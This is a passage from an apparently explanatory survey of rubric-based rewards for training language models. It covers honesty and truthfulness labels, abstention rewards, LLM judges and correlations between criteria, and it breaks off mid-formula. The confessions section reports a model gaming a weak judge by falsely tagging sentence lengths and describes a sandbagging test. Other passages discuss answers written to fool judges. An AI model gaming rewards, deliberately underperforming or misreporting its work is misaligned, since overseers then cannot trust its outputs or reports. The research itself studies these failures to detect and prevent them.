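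A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. One wrong answer at 80% doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, but developers can still score answers one at a time with the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting. The penalty is (p − c)², where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. But a wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets no penalty, just like a correct answer given with 100% confidence, so the rubric still needs a separate criterion for truthfulness.

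Developers can also reward a model for abstaining when it is unsure, or for reporting on its own answers.

### How UltraFeedback blurs the labels

UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, rates truthfulness and honesty separately. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2024) collected about 256,000 answers from 17 models and had GPT-4 rate each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To vary the answers, they also wrote a short description of each quality to use as a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's question. An honest assistant makes clear whether it knows the answer, uses words such as "probably" when it is unsure, and may say "I don't know". A truthful assistant keeps to the facts and the given context and makes nothing up.

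*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reuses these prompts in a newer version of the pipeline, but its appendix swaps the names of two descriptions. It reproduces both passages word for word, with the one about expressing uncertainty labelled "truthfulness" and the one about not making things up labelled "honesty". *RMBOOST* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) prints the same passages under their original names, so the swap seems to come from the newer paper.

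The mistake probably did no harm there. The pipeline picks a description at random for each answer, so the names make no difference, and the grading instructions are under the right names. If a rubric gave the two criteria different weights, the same mistake would change what the policy learns.

The grading instructions, which Melikidze and colleagues also took from UltraFeedback, have a more serious problem. The honesty scale asks whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and it treats an answer without hedging as confident. For the Suez question, it gives these scores:

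| Answer | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| "1869" | 5 |
| "Probably 1869" | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 3 |
| "Probably 1859" | 2 |
| "1859" | 1 |

On plain, unhedged answers, the honesty scale measures truthfulness. A model that gives the wrong answer, "1859", gets the lowest score even if it believes it, the same score as a lie. A model that gives the correct answer, "1869", gets the highest score even if it believes the answer is false.

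It would also be a poor reward for expressing uncertainty. Suppose the policy's chance of being right is q. On average, a plain answer earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. A hedged answer earns 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q, and "I don't know" always earns 3. All three are equal when q is one half. Above that, the plain answer earns the most, and below it, "I don't know" does. "Probably" is never the best choice, although the description of honesty specifically recommends it. (This applies to questions with a single short answer. The scale can give a 5 to a longer answer with minor mistakes if it says exactly where the doubt lies.)

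An error can also lower more than one rating. The truthfulness scale measures how much of an answer the model has made up, and the helpfulness scale gives its lowest score to answers with significant inaccuracies. A confident false claim can therefore lower three of the four ratings. Conciseness has no scale of its own and is considered only under helpfulness, alongside comprehensiveness. The two highest helpfulness scores go to answers that are "extensive" or "in-depth".

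Separate ratings may still be more useful than a single overall one. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the separate ratings and another on overall ratings. Both models started from LLaMA2-13B and were also trained on other preference data. The first predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. But GPT-4 rated four answers side by side when it gave the separate ratings and not when it gave the overall ones, which could explain the difference.

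### Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, train models using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. UltraFeedback's honesty scale ranks these outcomes in the same order, but Wei and colleagues call the quality they reward truthfulness.

This reward separates the two answers that tied in the Suez example. The long and short correct answers now each earn +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and the wrong year earns −1. The advantages are +0.90 for both correct answers, −0.30 for "I don't know" and −1.51 for the wrong year. The earlier rubric ranked "I don't know" above the long correct answer.

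Wei and colleagues compare the three-level reward with a two-level reward, which gives −1 to everything except a correct answer. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, both receive −1 under the two-level reward, and the policy learns nothing from the group. With three levels, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

The reward for abstaining determines how sure the policy should be before it answers. A guess with a chance q of being right gets an average reward of 2q − 1. If the reward for abstaining is a, guessing has a higher expected reward only when q is greater than (1 + a)/2. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The model was given retrieved documents, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged the answers. The top row shows the results for the two-level reward.

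| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstains more at higher thresholds, as the formula predicts. Before training, it answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. Compared with the two-level reward, a neutral reward for abstaining lowered the share of wrong answers by 20.1 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 3.7 points.

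Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward because it gives the highest "truthfulness score", the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The neutral reward also trains the model to maximise this same quantity. If an abstention were worth half as much as a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score highest, by about two points. The right reward for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

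The loss of correct answers is larger on other tests. Across four question-answering benchmarks, the same model averaged 44.4% correct and 18.8% wrong answers with the three-level reward, compared with 52.2% and 47.7% with the two-level reward. Without retrieved documents, three-level training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6% and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

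The group comparison discourages a model trained this way from learning to abstain from everything. When a group contains a correct answer, abstaining earns less than the best answer, and Wei and colleagues found that abstentions in such groups became rarer during training. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstentions became more common. The Llama model abstained on 84.5% of a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly. It abstained on only 2.7% of grade-school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, and its accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

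They also tried to take the model's knowledge into account directly. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, gave +1 for abstaining on it. This lowered the average truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest the labels went out of date because they were fixed before training, while the model's knowledge kept changing.

None of these rewards measures what the model believes, so a lucky guess earns +1 and a sincere error earns −1. The three-level reward still encourages honesty about uncertainty, because it makes abstaining the better choice when the model is probably wrong.

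### Separate heads for helpfulness and honesty

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give Llama-3.1-8B separate output layers, or heads, for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. A head turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and a language model normally has only one. The three heads share the rest of the network. Each head learns from pairs of answers with different UltraFeedback ratings for its quality, and training makes the higher-rated answer more likely relative to the other. Users can then choose one head or average all three.

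In one example where the goals align, a user asks how to scan files automatically for credit card numbers. The help head writes a usable script, but the script prints the card numbers it finds, and the instructions say to install a module that already comes with Python. The honest head's script records only the file paths and warns against storing the numbers. Averaging the heads combines the help head's clearer presentation with the honest head's better-grounded content.

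In another example, a user provides a passage and asks what Real Madrid's president thinks about Ronaldo's contract. The help head's answer includes speculation about Ronaldo's future that the passage doesn't support. The honest head's answer contains only information from the passage, so it is more reliable but has less interpretation.

The honest head is better in both cases, mainly because it keeps card numbers off the screen in one and keeps to the passage in the other. The first is a matter of security and the second is what UltraFeedback calls truthfulness, so neither is mainly about expressing the model's beliefs faithfully. The scores also suggest that the labels overlap. The honest head scored 0.352 for honesty and 0.230 for truthfulness, and the truth head scored 0.346 and 0.229. The shared network may explain some of this similarity, and the reward models that produced the scores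 learned from the same UltraFeedback ratings.

Helpfulness and honesty conflict in 24.2% of samples in this data. Shen and colleagues collected 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful answer is the less honest one. Training a single head on these pairs lowered helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.340 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.073. With separate heads, both scores rose above their original levels. The help head scored 0.620 for helpfulness and 0.350 for honesty, and the honest head scored 0.605 and 0.360.

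For comparison, they also used ordinary reinforcement learning, in a setup closer to a rubric reward. They added the three reward signals with equal weights and trained on the total with proximal policy optimization. Compared with the untrained model, helpfulness rose to 0.676, but honesty fell to 0.292 and truthfulness fell from 0.189 to 0.146, even though honesty and truthfulness together had two thirds of the weight. Perhaps helpfulness was easier to raise, but the experiment doesn't test this.

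### Confessions

Honesty can also lower a model's reward on other criteria. If an answer admits that it missed a word limit, the judge will notice a failure it might otherwise have overlooked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this penalty by adding a second output, called a confession.

After its main answer, the model writes a report in response to a system message. In it, the model lists all the explicit and implicit instructions, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated in its answer therefore keeps the reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

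OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average probability that it broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. Because this is the probability of both happening, the share of violations it didn't confess must be higher.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

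*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of expected reward. If a real attempt at the task has a 10% chance of passing the judge and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick is the better choice for the main answer. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can support an honest admission with evidence, such as the code it used to cheat. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the trick has the higher expected reward.

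This reasoning is weaker if the judge tends to believe denials. A report that everything went well is about as hard to check as the answer itself. A model that can predict which denials the judge will accept may earn as much reward by lying as by telling the truth, so the result might not hold for more capable models.

OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An honesty criterion shouldn't penalise these sincere errors. A criterion that doesn't has an advantage over UltraFeedback's scale, which gives the lowest score to a sincere error stated confidently.

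Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the missed confessions on this test were borderline cases where the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit.

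Confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. Barak and colleagues add that a model's report may be entirely honest and still omit a problem nobody thought to ask about.

### Brevity, errors and lost caveats

Neither TruthRL nor the experiment with separate heads rewards conciseness as its own criterion, so they don't show whether asking for shorter answers makes a model less accurate. It could make the model more accurate, because a short answer makes fewer claims that might be wrong. But it could also make the model less accurate, because hedges and conditions are easy to cut, and correcting a mistaken question usually takes more words than going along with it.

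The savings question from RubricBench gives no interest rate, so a model has to assume one. "About 291,000, assuming 3% a year" is a usable answer. "About 291,000" is shorter, but by omitting the rate it presents an assumption as a fact. A judge that checks only the arithmetic might pass both answers on truthfulness and score the second higher on conciseness.

Developers can test for this before training by giving a model the same questions with and without an instruction to be brief. They should count errors in the main answer separately from errors in the supporting detail, because brief answers could otherwise look more accurate just because they contain less detail. They should also count missing caveats separately, since an answer can omit an important condition without saying anything false.

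If caveats do disappear, the developer can add a criterion for the necessary one, such as "States that the result depends on the interest rate". If the judge counts that caveat as padding and the new criterion has the same weight as the conciseness criterion, a response earns the same total reward with or without the caveat, so training doesn't favor keeping it. The developer then needs to give the caveat criterion a higher weight or specify in the conciseness criterion that necessary caveats don't count as padding.

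## Grading answers against the criteria

A criterion such as "States that the result depends on the interest rate" improves training only if the judge can tell which answers meet it. The judge's error rate depends on which model does the judging, what it reads, what form its verdict takes and how many criteria it grades at once.

### What the judge reads

In the most common arrangement, the judge reads the user's prompt, the policy's answer and one criterion, then writes a short explanation followed by "true" or "false". Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) started from this arrangement and changed one part at a time. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, each with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. They then used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge (a stronger judge that plays no part in training) to grade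 the policies on medical and scientific questions, which gave 16 comparisons for each change.

Asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of the 16, ahead of explaining first or not explaining at all. The advantage was clearest with the 3B judge, perhaps because a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. In an earlier study, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead found that GPT-3.5's scores for summaries correlated best with human scores when it analysed the summary first (0.52 on average, against 0.45 when it scored first and 0.40 when it gave only a score). Agreement with people and the quality of a trained policy are different measures, so it makes sense to test the order for each judge.

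Sometimes an answer doesn't contain enough information for the judge to decide whether it meets a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, lets the judge return "cannot assess" and lets the developer choose how to score that verdict. By default, it skips the criterion, which is risky in training because a policy could learn to be vague. With three equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets two and fails the third scores 2/3, but if it is too vague for the judge to assess the third, it scores 2/2. Giving zero for the unassessed criterion is safer when it covers something the answer was supposed to contain.

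### Yes or no, or a scale

Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to check by hand, but they give many answers the same reward. In an example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are ties, and the rewards give GRPO no information about which answer in a tied pair is better. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced the ties in every set-up and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Most of the gains were below two percentage points, and the largest was 3.2. GPT-OSS-20B's individual verdicts were less accurate on the 0-to-10 scale than when it answered yes or no. But a slightly less accurate judge can still give a more useful reward, because GRPO depends on differences between answers.

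Judges often miss the exact point on a scale. In *Autorubric*, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, in 87% of 100 synthetic conversations. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one step in 85% to 93%. The criteria differ in difficulty as well as format, so these results don't isolate the effect of using a scale, but they suggest that a one-step difference between two answers is weak evidence that one is better.

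The numbers on the scale also affect ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. Judges using −3 to 3 rated toxicity too high, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Such a shift does no harm in GRPO if it affects every answer equally.

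### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression affects every separate score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. A judge with this bias might pass a fluent, confident answer on truthfulness despite a wrong date, because the answer seems competent. The judge's truthfulness scores will then partly reflect the quality of the writing, so scores on the two criteria will be correlated even if fluent answers are no more accurate than clumsy ones. A rubric with three criteria may in effect reward one general impression. Correlations between criteria cannot show by themselves whether the qualities occur together in the answers or only in the judge's scores.

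Hu and colleagues tested in 2024 whether judges can tell different qualities of a text apart. They used GPT-4 to damage 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables in one respect at a time, with 18 kinds of edit. A good judge would lower its scores only for the damaged quality and any broader quality that includes it.

When GPT-3.5 graded texts edited to damage one quality, it also lowered its scores for other qualities. When an edit contradicted the source, its score for non-contradiction fell by 3.68 points on a five-point scale, but its score for grammar also fell by 2.78. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 points and the simplicity score by 1.30. Deleting a sentence was meant to damage informativeness but lowered that score by only 0.11 points. GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage but lowered unrelated scores even more. Telling the judge to consider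 only the stated criterion or to list faults first helped slightly and unreliably. The judges behaved similarly when the criterion was empty, which suggests that they were applying a built-in standard of quality.

Those models are now several generations old. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 newer ones in a pre-registered audit, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. The models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. Good essays tend to do well on all five, so correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model of each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty, then measured how strongly each judge's remaining errors were correlated across competencies.

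The average correlation between these errors was 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for trained human raters, which narrowly met the pre-registered threshold for a larger halo in models. However, the human figure came from English essays with different scoring categories. When the models scored those essays in the same categories as the humans, their errors were less correlated than the humans' errors. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the median model and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 for the median model and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans.

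Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the second comparison was not pre-registered and the halo measure is unstable. The same human raters' halo figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the models. A halo figure from one study is therefore weak evidence about a judge in another.

Another test in the same audit is more useful for designing a judge. Six cheap models rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This test was also exploratory, but it compared the same models on the same essays, so it avoids the problem that undermined the comparison with humans.

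A judge may also distinguish criteria better than its scores suggest. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they graded news summaries on one criterion at a time. For each criterion, they found a different set of a few dozen internal features that tracked expert ratings. Gemma's reported fluency scores disagreed with the experts (−0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but a simple predictor trained on 42 of these features reached 0.56. The wording of the fluency criterion may explain some of the gap, because it required text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case.

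### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Grading each criterion in a separate call takes more compute, because the judge has to process the prompt and the answer again each time. But in Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments, grading the whole rubric in one call produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons, and it made the judge less accurate in 7 of 8 set-ups. It also made the 3B judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

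The difference in accuracy nearly disappears with stronger judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion.

| Judge | Accuracy of whole-rubric grading, relative to separate calls | Cost, relative to separate calls | Verdicts that differ between the methods | Verdicts that differ when whole-rubric grading is repeated |
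|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 55% | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 56% | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 82% | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The small advantage for whole-rubric grading comes from one set of learners' essays. Without it, the two methods don't clearly differ in accuracy for any of the three judges. Luna's verdicts still differed between the methods on almost a quarter of the pairs, more than repeating the same request would explain. The two methods would therefore reward different answers in training, though the experiment didn't train a policy on either. Separate calls for each criterion remain the better default for a small judge or a rubric whose criteria are easily confused, while a strong judge can probably grade a long list of factual criteria together.

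The choice of judge affects the cost more than the method does. At the prices in this comparison, the separate verdicts cost about $1.80 in total with Luna, $4 with DeepSeek and $20 with Gemini. One pass over 20,000 prompts with 16 answers and 7.5 criteria each, as in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training, requires 2.4 million verdicts. For texts of similar length, those would cost roughly $900 with Luna, $2,000 with DeepSeek and $10,000 with Gemini.

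A cheaper option is a classifier that reads the whole rubric and returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The language model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each classifier was significantly less accurate than they were in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

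### False positives and false negatives

A judge makes a false positive error when it marks a criterion as met but the answer doesn't meet it, and a false negative error when it marks a criterion as unmet but the answer does meet it. Overall accuracy doesn't show how errors split between the two. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, given the correct answers. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but the labels came largely from a consensus of the same judges, which inflates the figure. More detailed prompts barely changed accuracy but lowered the share of errors that were false positives by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points.

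In GRPO, wrongly passing an answer and wrongly failing one have equal and opposite effects on a single group. If four answers all fail the only criterion but the judge passes one, that answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four meet the criterion but the judge fails one, that answer has an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58.

After the false negative, the policy moves from one good answer towards three other good answers, whereas after the false positive it moves towards a faulty answer and produces more like it. If the judge consistently passes those too, training keeps reinforcing the fault, while random mistakes tend to average out over many groups.

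False negatives can harm training. If a judge regularly misses an honest caveat worded in an unusual way, the policy will stop using that wording. If the judge misses the caveat however it is worded, the policy earns no reward for including it. When a criterion has a negative weight, a false negative instead lets a faulty answer keep reward it should have lost.

When fewer answers meet a criterion, a larger share of the judge's passes are mistakes. If 10 of every 100 answers meet the criterion, and the judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it passes 9 answers that meet the criterion and 9 that don't. Half of its passes are then wrong, even though it grades 90% of the answers correctly.

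The strictest judge doesn't always train the best policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that judges were more lenient when they gave the verdict before the explanation, but this order still led to the best policies in most of their comparisons. Their policies were very small, though, and might not have found the judge's weaknesses.

### When a program can check the criterion

When a program grades a criterion by comparing two dates, the quality of the writing doesn't affect the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) introduces RLR³, which uses such checks for individual criteria when training models to answer questions about images. A program can check about 61% of the criteria in the data for the system's judge, and the rest need a judge's opinion.

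For a checkable criterion, a language model called the extractor finds the relevant value in the answer, and a program compares it with the target. For the Suez question, the extractor would return the year in the answer, and the program would compare it with 1869. The extractor must return a value such as "1859", because a conclusion such as "the year is correct" would be a judge's opinion.

The extractor doesn't receive the target, because if the target were 1869, it might return 1869 for an answer that never gives a year. For criteria that require judgment, the judge receives a written reference but not the image, because it could work out the right answer from the image and credit the policy with it. The same model acts as extractor and judge. Training it on verdicts from several stronger models raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%.

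Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 they constructed to deserve no credit. The table shows three of the four kinds of constructed answer.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False positives: no final answer | False positives: wrong but plausible | False positives: written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
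| Model also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Extractor also sees the target | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The version without program checks looks slightly better on ordinary answers. Its weakness appears only on answers written to fool the judge, which resemble what a policy might discover during training. Even in the full system, which includes the checks, these answers still gained credit on 21.4% of checkable criteria, compared with 13.7% of criteria that needed an opinion. The program compares values correctly, but it relies on the extractor to pick the right one.

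Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks when trained with RLR³ than when rewarded only for the final answer. RLR³ also changed the rubric and how scores are combined, and the researchers used those same benchmarks to choose each run's best checkpoint. The tests on constructed answers are therefore better evidence for the checks themselves.

Conciseness is a good candidate for at least a partial check. In *Autorubric*, Gemini-3-Flash recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A word limit for each prompt would flag the long ones, and the judge could then decide whether the length was justified. Extraction can help check truthfulness when the answer depends on a date, a dose or a name. Assessing whether an answer conveys the right degree of doubt will usually require a judge.

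### A small audit before training

Because judges make many of the same errors, developers should compare a judge's verdicts with grades given by people. A developer can audit a rubric in a few days.

1. Sample several answers per prompt from the policy that will be trained. Add some that should fail, such as answers with no conclusion, plausible wrong answers and padded ones. Aim for at least 50 failures on each important criterion.
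2. Have two people grade every criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they can't agree on what a criterion requires, rewrite it before testing the judge.
3. Run the judge exactly as in training, with the same prompt, scale and model version.
4. Calculate two rates for each criterion. The false positive rate is the number of failing answers that the judge passed, divided by all failing answers. The false negative rate is the number of good answers that it failed, divided by all good answers. Small samples leave a wide margin: 5 false positives among 50 failing answers give a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.
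5. Start with the criteria where undeserved credit is most frequent and carries the most weight. Read the mistakes, then try clearer wording, a separate call, a program check or a stronger judge.
6. Test each repair on new answers, since a criterion rewritten around ten known mistakes will probably handle those ten. If the error rate is still high, drop the criterion from the reward and check that quality by hand instead.
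7. Keep the graded answers and run the judge on them again whenever its version changes. One model update in Sunkavalli's audit lowered essay scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.

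## Checking which criteria overlap and which conflict

A rubric can count one quality several times even when the judge grades every criterion correctly. Two criteria are redundant if their scores rise and fall together, and opposed if a higher score on one tends to come with a lower score on the other. The correlation between their scores measures both, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfectly redundant). It doesn't show why the scores are related, which a developer needs to know before changing the rubric.

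### Four causes of correlation

Two criteria may state the same requirement in different words. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has language models write rubrics from the viewpoints of several roles, found word-for-word copies even within one role's rubric. It deletes the copies because a repeated criterion would count several times. To find reworded copies, a developer can try to write one answer that meets the first criterion and fails the second, and another that does the reverse. If neither is possible, the criteria are duplicates.

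If only one of those answers is possible, one quality depends on the other. By Cui and colleagues' definition of helpfulness, for example, an answer must be true to be fully helpful, but it can be true and still useless. The task can also create dependence. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), human experts graded reports by AI research agents on criteria that include accurate data and correct calculations. An agent that invents its input figures will also get the calculations wrong, but an agent with the right figures can still make arithmetic errors.

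Scores on unrelated criteria can be correlated because they share a cause. A capable model, for example, tends to get the facts, structure and tone right together. Answer length can create both positive and negative correlations. A long answer has more chances to include required points, so scores on the criteria that check for those points rise together while the conciseness score falls. Comparing answers of similar length shows how much of each correlation remains.

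The last cause is the judge's halo effect. One sign is that different raters produce different correlations. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), ratings of truthfulness and accuracy correlated at 0.92 for language models and 0.71 for people. The models may have blurred the two qualities, but people's ratings may also have been less consistent, and random inconsistency lowers a correlation. Comprehensibility and truthfulness showed the opposite pattern, correlating at 0.20 for the models and 0.32 for people. A better test for a halo is to score the two criteria in separate calls, or have a program check one of them, and see whether the correlation drops.

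A model's scores on different criteria can overlap almost completely. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) had three language models grade student work on coverage, reasoning and clarity, and the sub-scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. For Qwen, the other two sub-scores predicted about 98% of the variance in the coverage score. Scores that overlap this much can't be used to tell how much each quality matters. In regressions that predicted the instructors' grades, the coefficient for clarity was negative with DeepSeek's scores and positive with Gemini's.

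### What people and models have measured

The best-known figures from human raters come from two Nvidia datasets. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.85. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of the unrounded correlation), and all four other ratings together account for 73.0%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore add almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness based on correctness, although each contribution was statistically significant because there were so many answers.

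In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.94. The researchers suggest that the newer models almost always wrote coherently, so differences in helpfulness came mainly from correctness. Coherence's correlation with helpfulness did fall, from 0.63 to 0.50, which fits this explanation. But *HelpSteer2* also had at least three people rate each answer instead of one, and it discarded answers whose helpfulness ratings differed widely. Both steps reduce random error, which would raise the correlation even if nothing else had changed. The same people gave both ratings, so a halo effect could also have contributed. Verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.06.

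Judge models have produced even higher correlations between criteria that sound different. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, audited Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations were above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

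The judges gave all their scores in a single call, which might suggest a halo effect. When the researchers asked for one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models did not. Predicting each judge's overall verdict from its five scores left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Conciseness was fairly distinct from the other criteria, but the judges ignored it in their overall verdicts. All four judges are old models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

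Human experts separated the criteria better in the consulting benchmark. Asthana and colleagues collected 210 reports from three agents on 70 tasks, and consultants graded each report from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format. The correlation between pairs of criteria averaged about 0.60, ranging from 0.45 for data integrity and format to 0.74 for data integrity and execution precision. The researchers conclude that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities instead of five.

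They still found a use for every criterion. Twelve reports passed at least 80% of the automatic checks but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, which was execution precision in five reports, data integrity in four and format in three. Execution precision and data integrity, the most strongly correlated pair in the rubric, account for nine of the twelve. Their correlation of 0.74 leaves 45% of the variance unshared, so a serious mistake can lower one score and not the other. Neither rigour nor relevance was the only low score in any of the twelve, but reports that scored higher on them were more likely to be accepted.

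How much criteria overlap also depends on how they are defined. HelpSteer defines correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, so completeness is part of it. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) scores correctness and completeness separately, and they correlated at only 0.17 over 11,892 answers. Practicality and safety correlated at 0.63 on the same answers.

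### Why training depends on correlations within a prompt

All these figures come from answers pooled across many prompts and, in most cases, several models. GRPO compares only one policy's answers to a single prompt, and within that group the correlation between two criteria can have the opposite sign.

Suppose a policy answers an easy question four times, and every answer is true and concise. On a hard question, it gives one answer that is true but long, one that is concise but false, and two that are both long and false. Across all eight answers, truthfulness and conciseness correlate at +0.47, because every answer to the easy question meets both criteria. Among the four answers to the hard question, they correlate at −0.33. The answers to the easy question all get the same reward and so have no effect on training, which means the policy learns only from the hard question, where the criteria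 conflict. Pooling answers from a strong model and a weak one can hide a conflict in the same way, so a comparison of many models can make opposed criteria look redundant.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the relationship exactly for a small training step. The average score on a criterion changes by approximately

step size × average over prompts of Cov(sₘ, r)

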